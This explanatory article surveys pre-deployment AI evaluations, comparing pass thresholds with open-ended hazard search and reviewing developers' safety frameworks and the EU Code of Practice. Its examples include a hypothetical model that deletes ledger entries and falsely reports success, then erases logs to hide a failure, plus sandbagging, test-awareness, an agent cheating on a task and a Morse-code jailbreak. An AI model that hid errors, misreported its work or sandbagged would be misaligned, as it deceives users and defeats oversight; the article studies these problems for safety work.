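# Scope and timing of pre-deployment AI evaluations: pass thresholds and open-ended hazard search

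## What pre-deployment evaluations are and what they can ask

A pre-deployment evaluation is a systematic test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before it goes into use. Most of the models tested are general-purpose ones that write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The results help developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Evaluators may check whether a model crosses a threshold set in advance or search for dangers that nobody has listed.

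In a hypothetical case, evaluators test a company's new model, Marten, before release. They check whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, break into a corporate network, or copy itself to an outside server, and whether it refuses 2,000 harmful requests. Marten passes every test, and the results are correct, but none of the tests involves bookkeeping. Three weeks after release, an accountancy firm that uses Marten to reconcile its clients' ledgers finds entries missing. Whenever two totals did not match and a deadline was close, the model had deleted the problem entries and reported that the ledger balanced.

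### Hazards, capabilities and propensities

Marten's habit of deleting entries is a hazard, meaning a property of a model, or of the setting in which it runs, that could lead to harm. Risk also takes into account how likely and how severe the harm is. If a firm backs up its ledgers every hour, the hazard is the same but the risk is much smaller. The distinction comes from safety engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, defines it in nearly the same terms. The paper also shows that people can agree on the definition and still disagree about which hazards to list. Its example is goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards an objective that only approximates what they want. Some evaluators might count this as a hazard in any system, and others only in a superintelligent system that schemes against its makers,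 so they would write different tests.

A capability is what a model can do when pushed, and a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of a model that can write malicious code but does so only on explicit request. Evaluators would need a coding test to detect the model's skill and observations of its everyday behaviour to detect its restraint. The two properties are hard to distinguish in practice, because a model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest or know more.

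*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference held that April, connects this pair of terms to hazard and risk. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities to assess a hazard, and for propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. In Marten's case, any program with the right permissions could have deleted the row, so propensity mattered more than capability.

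A model's first attempt at a task may fall well short of its best, so evaluators try to bring out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. This is called elicitation. One common technique is to have the model produce many answers and keep the best. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much elicitation can change a result. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then put the same model inside better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

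Evaluators cannot responsibly ask a model to help make a pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works. For tasks this dangerous, they use a proxy test, a safe or inexpensive task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as exam questions on laboratory technique or a harmless procedure that requires the same skills. Barnett and Thiergart point out that every such test assumes performance on the proxy predicts performance on the real task. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out a real attack, because real attacks are not drawn from that set.

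A model may also recognise that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. One worry is that it will sandbag, or perform below its ability, perhaps to avoid restrictions. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

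### Two questions

A threshold test checks whether a model is above a pass threshold, which is a level of capability or behaviour, fixed before testing, that decides whether the model may proceed or needs more safeguards. Evaluators also need a set of tasks and a rule for turning performance on those tasks into a verdict. The verdict is "above", "below" or, quite often, "we cannot tell". An unclear verdict can still lead to more safeguards. In 2025 several companies added them to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those with authority over the release, usually the developer's own managers, act on the verdict, and many of them work from a published framework that ties thresholds to safeguards.

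In an open-ended search, evaluators ask what could go wrong with a model. They need access to the model, time, and enough variety in their expertise to suspect different things. They have no fixed list of what counts as a finding. They describe what the model did, under what conditions, and how to make it happen again. For Marten, the description might have read "deletes ledger entries that block a match when a deadline is near". A search has no pass mark, so finding nothing may reflect a short or unimaginative effort as easily as a safe model. The first people to act on a finding are the engineers who can retrain the model or put a filter around it, and the evaluators who write the next list of tests. Managers then have to decide whether the finding should delay the release, without a threshold agreed beforehand.

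An open-ended search has no pass threshold, which is its main weakness and the main argument for threshold tests. If a developer publishes a threshold before seeing the result, outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. After a search, a developer can always decide that an alarming finding was not alarming enough. But someone has to think of a danger before anyone can set a threshold for it. The familiar tests for help with biological weapons exist because people once asked, without a list of dangers to test for, what a capable model might do.

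Standard risk management makes a similar division. Bengio and colleagues separate risk identification (finding, recognising and describing risks) from risk analysis and evaluation (determining the level of a risk and comparing it with set criteria). However, they classify tests for specific dangerous capabilities as identification, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail) as analysis and evaluation, where one might have expected the reverse.

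The same method can be used for a threshold test or an open-ended search. For a threshold test, a developer could ask twelve red-teamers to spend forty hours each trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a model, and agree in advance that a single success will block the release. For an open-ended search, the developer could give the same people the same access and time, but ask them to report whatever worries them. A test designed to measure a capability can also turn up something unexpected. Grey and Segerie mention an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated on a task instead of solving it. The evaluators could not tell from that run whether the agent had the skill they wanted to measure, but they learned something about its behaviour.

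### Four ways to miss a hazard

Either kind of evaluation can miss a hazard because nobody looked for it, the test did not trigger it, it was too rare to appear in the sample, or it arose after the test. Marten's fault could have been missed for any of these reasons.

Evaluators can only test for what they think of, and Barnett and Thiergart give a reason to expect evaluators to miss things: models learn from different material than people do, and in different ways. A language model also trained on genomic data, for instance, might spot biological threats that humans overlook. Adding tests helps only up to a point. Grey and Segerie observe that every new dimension of testing multiplies the number of scenarios to cover. Ten kinds of task, ten sets of tools and ten kinds of user already produce a thousand scenarios.

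Now suppose that the evaluators had thought to test how Marten handles ledgers. They give it a practice set with no deadline and no permission to delete anything, and it behaves perfectly. The test covers the hazard but doesn't trigger it. Weak elicitation, a poor proxy test, evaluation awareness, or simply a difference between the test and the job can all have this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that the deployed system has.

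Whether a test missed a hazard because nobody asked about it or because the test failed to bring it out depends on how finely one describes the hazard. Song and colleagues cite a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. A test that asks about bombs only in plain English covers the topic but misses this failure. Asking about bombs in more varied ways might have exposed it, whereas adding more topics to the test would not have.

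A hazard can also be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose that Marten deletes entries in one ledger job out of every 5,000, and that evaluators run 200 realistic jobs, with deadlines and permissions. The chance that they see no deletions is (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰, or about 96%. If customers then run 100,000 such jobs a day, about 20 ledgers will lose entries daily. Larger samples would make a deletion more likely to show up in testing, but they are expensive. Grey and Segerie estimate that properly assessing performance on a single benchmark (a standardised set of test tasks) takes more than 100,000 calls to a model. A developer also has many hazards to check.

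Finally, Marten might have handled ledgers without error during the test, then begun deleting entries after an update or after the accountancy firm connected it to a new tool. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer who made such a change after testing and then reran the old benchmarks would have seen little sign of these errors.

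When a hazard comes to light after a pre-deployment evaluation, either the evaluators missed it or it arose later. If they could have produced the behaviour with the means available at the time of the test, their elicitation was inadequate. If the behaviour depends on a later update, tool or way of using the model, more effort during the test would not have exposed it, and evaluators could at most have allowed for it in their judgement.

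### From training to release and after

How much can change after a test depends on when in a model's life the test is run. Bengio and colleagues divide a model's life into six stages, which often overlap. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, typically alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specifications. They then combine it with other components, such as content filters, web access and a chat window, to make a system that people can use, such as ChatGPT, which uses the model GPT-5. Finally, they deploy the system, then monitor and update it.

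Evaluators at different stages therefore test different things, and each update changes what is being tested again. Testing the bare model gives no information about the filter added later, and testing the finished system may show only that the filter works.

"Pre-deployment" can mean before a company's own employees use a model or before the public does. Bengio and colleagues count internal deployment and public release as a single stage, but the difference matters for the timing of evaluations. According to their review, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Internal deployment often comes first, and some tests done before public release come after months of use by employees. A thorough test just before public release may be early enough to address misuse by outsiders. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it may be too late for a model that acts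 against its developer's intentions, since training and internal use could lead to a loss of control.

### What current tests can rule out

Song and colleagues judge that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The word "given" means that this applies even to hazards that evaluators have named and looked for, not only to those nobody has imagined. This is an unquantified expert judgement from a document that argues for more research into testing. However, the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a personal capacity, and developers have little to gain from casting doubt on their own tests. The judgement also still seems current. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that reliable testing before deployment had become harder over the previous year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety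 Research Priorities* (2026), which succeeded Song and colleagues' document that July, still opens its chapter on risk assessment with system evaluations.

Specialists disagree about whether dangerous-capability tests give upper or lower bounds on what a model can do. Grey and Segerie say they give upper bounds, meaning the most that a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart say they can only give lower bounds, because a success proves that the model can do at least that much, while a failure may only show that the evaluators did not find the right approach. Much of the disagreement is over whether to describe the tests by what they aim to show or by what they can actually show. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that tests cannot conclusively prove a capability absent, noting that GPT-4 seemed unable to play the computer game Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable scaffolding.

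Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception, for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need only be better than any attacker at drawing out what a model can do, even if they don't find everything. They may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the freedom to train it specifically for the dangerous task. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluations met this standard in practice. Evaluators also lose their advantage if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because attackers can then do nearly everything to it that the evaluators did.

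## How a pass threshold becomes a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would give too much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Its staff must first decide who that person might be and how much help is too much. They then choose proxy tests, decide how much elicitation to attempt, and judge how close to the threshold a result can come before it causes concern. Each choice can change the verdict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its own choices in some detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave Anthropic's the highest score, which was only 34%.

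### Threat model and threshold

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a known weapon. In the other, a better-resourced team, possibly including experts, develops a new one. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

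To turn a threat model into a threshold, the developer has to say which model capabilities would make the threat serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that currently limits the development of new weapons. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs would no longer need to recruit one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists.

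Careful readers could disagree about what "significantly" means here, and the definitions also change. In February, Anthropic described the danger from new weapons as damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, it revised the threshold to cover weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, saying this fit the threat model better.

### Proxy tests and elicitation

Evaluators use proxy tests to cover parts of the CB-2 scenario. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, computational biology problems, and red-teaming by experts. It also lists uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

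Someone then has to decide what these results imply about the whole scenario. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a model released in September 2026, found that Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 rested mostly on red-teaming sessions in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical guidance. This is reasonable evidence, since judgement is much of what a rare specialist contributes. But it depends on the opinions of the people who ran the sessions, and another panel might have disagreed.

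Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, which are copies saved at different points in training. Some had no safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Different snapshots did best in different subjects, and Anthropic combined the highest scores from all of them. The combined profile may describe a more capable model than any single snapshot, which errs on the side of caution. But combining scores does not correct for weak methods used on every snapshot. In one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges, on its web page of policy changes, that some of its tests up to October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers.

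Evaluators must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue for doing both in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They gave four models, all now old, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that an attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, so they would have looked equally risky on the questions alone. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

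### Safety margin and decision

Models improve after testing, and tests underestimate them, so a result just below the threshold gives little assurance of safety. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a safety margin of six times the model's effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). Doubling the computation and tripling the efficiency of the algorithms would use up that margin. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the margin.

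Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. This wording implies less precision than the tests can deliver, but it gives outsiders less to check.

For Opus 4.6, specialist teams summarised the results in a report, and a separate internal team criticised it. Anthropic's chief executive, whose company sells the model, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model was safe enough to release. Under the current policy, the board and a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if the case for release relies heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks.

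Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous help with weapons. It did so for Claude Opus 4, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for the development of new weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against the development of new weapons anyway. In September, Anthropic also placed the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

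### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention | At High, have safeguards in place before release; at Critical, during development too |
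| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | CB-2: the model replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | At CB-1, maintain filters, access controls and security; at CB-2, extend protections at least as strong to more uses |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Before release, make a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, for internal review |

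OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds are similar, but "help" has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year matters because a developer that compared each model with its predecessor could find little added help every time, even as the total help kept growing. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so its evaluators have to estimate both how much a model helps and what people would do with that help. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach the main threshold before the next round of tests.

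OpenAI also uses the labels High and Critical for cybersecurity, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it placed a model at Critical for the first time. It had already begun to rewrite its framework by August, when Constantin (2026) reported the change in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

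In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change, separating what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. For CB-2, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat a model's safeguards or misuse a stolen copy, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

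Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. "Highly capable" refers to a separate threshold, for automating AI research. A model that crossed only CB-2 would trigger stronger protections but neither promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

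### Showing that a model is below a threshold

A model may fail a test only because evaluators did not elicit its full capabilities. To show that a model is below a threshold, evaluators therefore need to use tests that a dangerous model would pass, give the model a fair chance to pass them, and find that it clearly fails. Failing to show that the model is above the threshold is not enough, since a team that ran no tests would also fail to show this.

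A release decision therefore depends on who has to prove what. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Some tests used to support this argument are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that cannot correct mistakes in a routine laboratory protocol probably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon, but evaluators learn little about that ability from a model that passes.

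*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) came much closer to testing the real task. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a biology laboratory with help from either language models or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. About four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The study also pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

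Suppose a developer had decided beforehand that "significant" help meant doubling a novice's chance of success on a typical task. With the same data, these models would pass if the developer treated a model as below the threshold unless a trial clearly showed an effect, but not if the trial had to rule out a doubling. Too few people in either group finished for the main outcome to show whether the models helped that much.

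The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about models released a year later. Realistic laboratory trials take months to run and analyse, and developers may replace the models in that time. The results also don't show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out dangerous help, and the trial did not rule it out either.

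### When models reach the top score

A proxy test that models once failed becomes much less useful when they start to pass it. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article apparently from early 2025, gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% achieved by human experts with internet access. Once models approach the maximum, evaluators can no longer use the test to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, or use a low score to argue that a model is harmless. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because correcting instructions is only a small part of making a weapon.

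Evaluators can respond with harder tests, but these take time to design. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in May 2026. Evaluators can also rely more on people's judgement. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily have ruled out its threshold for automating AI research. The company then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, although some thought better scaffolding might bring it close. This evidence is weak because the group was small and had a stake in the company. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its higher thresholds, including the one for weapons, was getting harder.

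A developer can also switch from arguing that its model is incapable to arguing that its safeguards will hold. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher quoted in Transformer, predicted that the incapability argument would fail within a year. He was largely right about Anthropic when it comes to help with known weapons, for which the company now relies on filters, access controls and monitoring. But in September 2026 it was still arguing that its models were not capable enough to help with new weapons. Evaluators who test safeguards measure different things, such as how much effort an attacker needs to get past a filter, so they need a new threshold.

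### The case for fixed thresholds

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent heavily on it, and competitors may be about to release their own. A threshold published in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain away an alarming result. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each level of danger with a level of protection the developer must reach, and committing to pause if it cannot. They add that when a developer states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see whether it later accepts more.

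Fixed thresholds also allow comparison between developers' models. If two developers measure novices' success against the same baseline, with similar tests and effort, a government can tell which model needs stronger protection. This is mostly not yet possible, because the three developers' definitions and methods differ.

Finally, outsiders can hold a developer to a threshold, or at least dispute whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*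 (2026) reports that five days later Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. There is no evidence that the review caused this statement, but METR could not have made its criticism so precisely if Anthropic had promised only to be careful.

Developers can also be held legally accountable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also supply a framework that defines tiers of risk.

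### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call any threshold arbitrary. In their chemistry study, Bowen and colleagues set one at 60% correct answers purely for illustration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and fell below it. A 50% threshold would have put the same model above the line, though it would have been no more dangerous. Defenders can reply that speed limits are also arbitrary, and that a roughly sensible limit is better than none. This reply works best when a small difference in score leads to a small difference in treatment. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes something similar, with warning levels between the main thresholds based on how many obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon.

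The complaint that developers rewrite their own rules is harder to answer. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new weapons in May. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some developers' commitments weakened over time without clear justification. Some revisions do correct mistakes. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. The company later decided that the abilities it had specified did not justify those safeguards, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. A public record of changes and the reasons for them helps outsiders tell a correction from a weakened commitment, but it cannot prevent developers from weakening their commitments. Anthropic gave up its original commitment to pause in a published document that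 explained why.

A fixed threshold may also encourage developers to focus on passing the test. They could train a model to do badly on familiar questions, or stop looking for better prompts once its score is well below the threshold. Even honest evaluators may spend their time on the required tests and neglect everything else. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and Stelling and colleagues scored most developers near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

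Developers can reduce this problem by defining the threshold as something a person could do with the model's help, and changing the tests as models improve. They can also let outside evaluators keep some questions secret and do their own elicitation. But the more often the tests change, the harder it is to compare this year's model with last year's, and secret questions leave the public with less to check.

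## How the hazards to be tested are chosen

Someone has to decide which hazards should have a threshold before anyone can debate where to set it. Developers mostly make this choice themselves, though a European code of practice and some American laws now limit their freedom.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out explicit rules for inclusion. The company first reviews what its models might do, using its own research and advice from outside specialists, industry bodies and the US government. A capability then becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures before each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

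- Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: people could not have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
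- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In April 2025, OpenAI tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

Help with making a known biological weapon meets all five criteria. The causal path follows the stages OpenAI tests, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to releasing the weapon. Evaluators can write questions about each stage and check whether a model can solve laboratory problems or order ingredients online. A contagious agent could kill thousands of people, and nobody can recall it once it is spreading. The hazard is net new if a novice could not have made the weapon in 2021 with a search engine and textbooks. Measurability is the weakest of the five here, because the laboratory trial with 153 novices was inconclusive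 about how much the models helped.

Gradual emotional dependence is a harder case. Suppose a lonely man begins talking to a chatbot every evening. Over eight months he stops seeing his friends, and when he becomes seriously depressed he tells only the chatbot. The causal path is plausible, and the total harm could be severe. If 500 million people used the chatbot and dependence gravely harmed one in 100,000 of them each year, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether those injuries must come from one event.

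Whether dependence on chatbots is a net new hazard is debatable. People became dependent on games, gambling and one another long before chatbots, but no earlier product could hold intimate conversations with millions of people at once for a few dollars a month. The hazard probably fails the measurability criterion, because it develops over months of a particular person's use of a model. Evaluators can count how often a model flatters users or discourages them from logging off, but they would need to follow real users to learn whether this behavior predicts harm.

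It also seems to fail the last criterion, because the harm builds up slowly and the developer can change the model before most of it occurs. This is a sensible reason to treat the hazard differently from an epidemic, provided somebody notices the harm in time. But a slow harm spread thinly over a large population is easy to miss, and the developer may have no test for it.

OpenAI says it studies its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, and that its other safety work covers many harms below the severity bar. It removed persuasion from the tracked list in the same revision, arguing that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. But the framework has no capability threshold for persuasion or for effects on emotional well-being that could delay a release.

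### What measurability leaves out

Four of the criteria describe the danger itself, while measurability depends on the current state of testing. If two hazards were equally dangerous but only one had a good test, only that one would qualify.

OpenAI keeps a second list, of Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. The list also includes autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown. OpenAI considered the threat models too immature for the tracked list.

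Sandbagging is also on the research list, but it is hard to measure for a different reason. A model that hides its abilities well will look much like one that lacks them. OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. A hazard on the research list can therefore still affect how OpenAI treats a model.

A hazard that nobody has described cannot get onto either list. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its earlier framework, included a workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version instead provides for reviews of the tracked list, periodically or when the company learns something significant.

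Requiring thresholds to be measurable allows outsiders to check them. But good tests take work to develop, and a team with a release date will usually start with the tests it has to run, so a hazard without a good test may stay without one.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, starts from a wider set of risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. In a note in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the chapter's obligations.

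Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a company identifies risks by first listing what its model might do, starting from broad types such as risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. It must consider general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. The company includes four risks regardless of the result: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

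Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its list of tracked hazards three months earlier. OpenAI now publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU, which it uses alongside the *Preparedness Framework*. A hazard can therefore be missing from OpenAI's tracked list and still fall under its European commitments.

Emotional dependence could fall under one of the broad types, risks to public health. But according to the drafters' note, a systemic risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company could argue that a small companion chatbot also makes people dependent, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. Critics could reply that a more capable model remembers more, converses better and would create stronger attachments. Measure 2.1 leaves this judgement to the company, though the company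 has to report its process to the AI Office.

Measurability matters at a later stage in the Code than in OpenAI's framework. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on model capabilities, for the systemic risks it has identified, and applies a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four risks that are always on the list. A company following the Code therefore cannot drop a risk merely for lack of a good test. The Code's preamble supports this approach by invoking the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are missing or poor.

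### Open-ended testing under Measure 3.2

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing. This testing aims to improve understanding of a systemic risk by looking for unexpected behaviours, emergent properties and the limits of what the model can do. This could mean searching for new kinds of risk, or only examining the risks already on the list in a less scripted way.

The structure of the Code favours the narrower reading. Measure 3.2 belongs to a commitment to analyse "each identified systemic risk", and identification comes earlier, under Measure 2.1. Suppose the evaluators of Marten, the hypothetical model that deleted ledger entries, were testing for cyber offence. They could give it a simulated company network and no script, and discover that it erased system logs after a failed attack. Finding this unexpected behaviour within a known risk would meet the requirements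 of Measure 3.2, but the evaluators would have had no reason to give Marten a set of accounts.

Other parts of the Code support a broader reading. The steps of risk analysis may need repeating, and Measure 2.1 requires a company to consider relevant information about its model when it compiles the list. If the evaluators saw Marten erase logs to hide a failure, they might suspect that it would conceal mistakes in other work, and the company would have to consider that suspicion the next time it identified risks. Under the Code, companies should also broaden or deepen their assessment in response to quick tests between full assessments, monitoring after release, and serious incidents. The Code's provisions are also meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

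On balance, Measure 3.2 requires a company to look more widely at risks it has already identified, while Measure 2.1 requires it to take account of anything relevant that turns up. Neither clearly requires it to spend time looking for unknown kinds of hazard. CSET likewise describes the chapter as being about testing against "foreseeable harms".

A company could still choose to do more. In a framework document keyed to the Code, METR puts exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming in a section separate from the standards for ordinary evaluations. That section also covers what to do with the findings. A later METR document (2025) lists open-ended testing as part of the general evaluation method, alongside safety margins. If open-ended search is treated separately, a company could give it its own staff and budget, which would make it easier for an auditor to see whether the search took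 place.

### How the developers' frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a rating that scored open-ended red-teaming separately from coverage of known risks. They scored each of 65 criteria from 0% ("not mentioned at all") to 100%. One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained.

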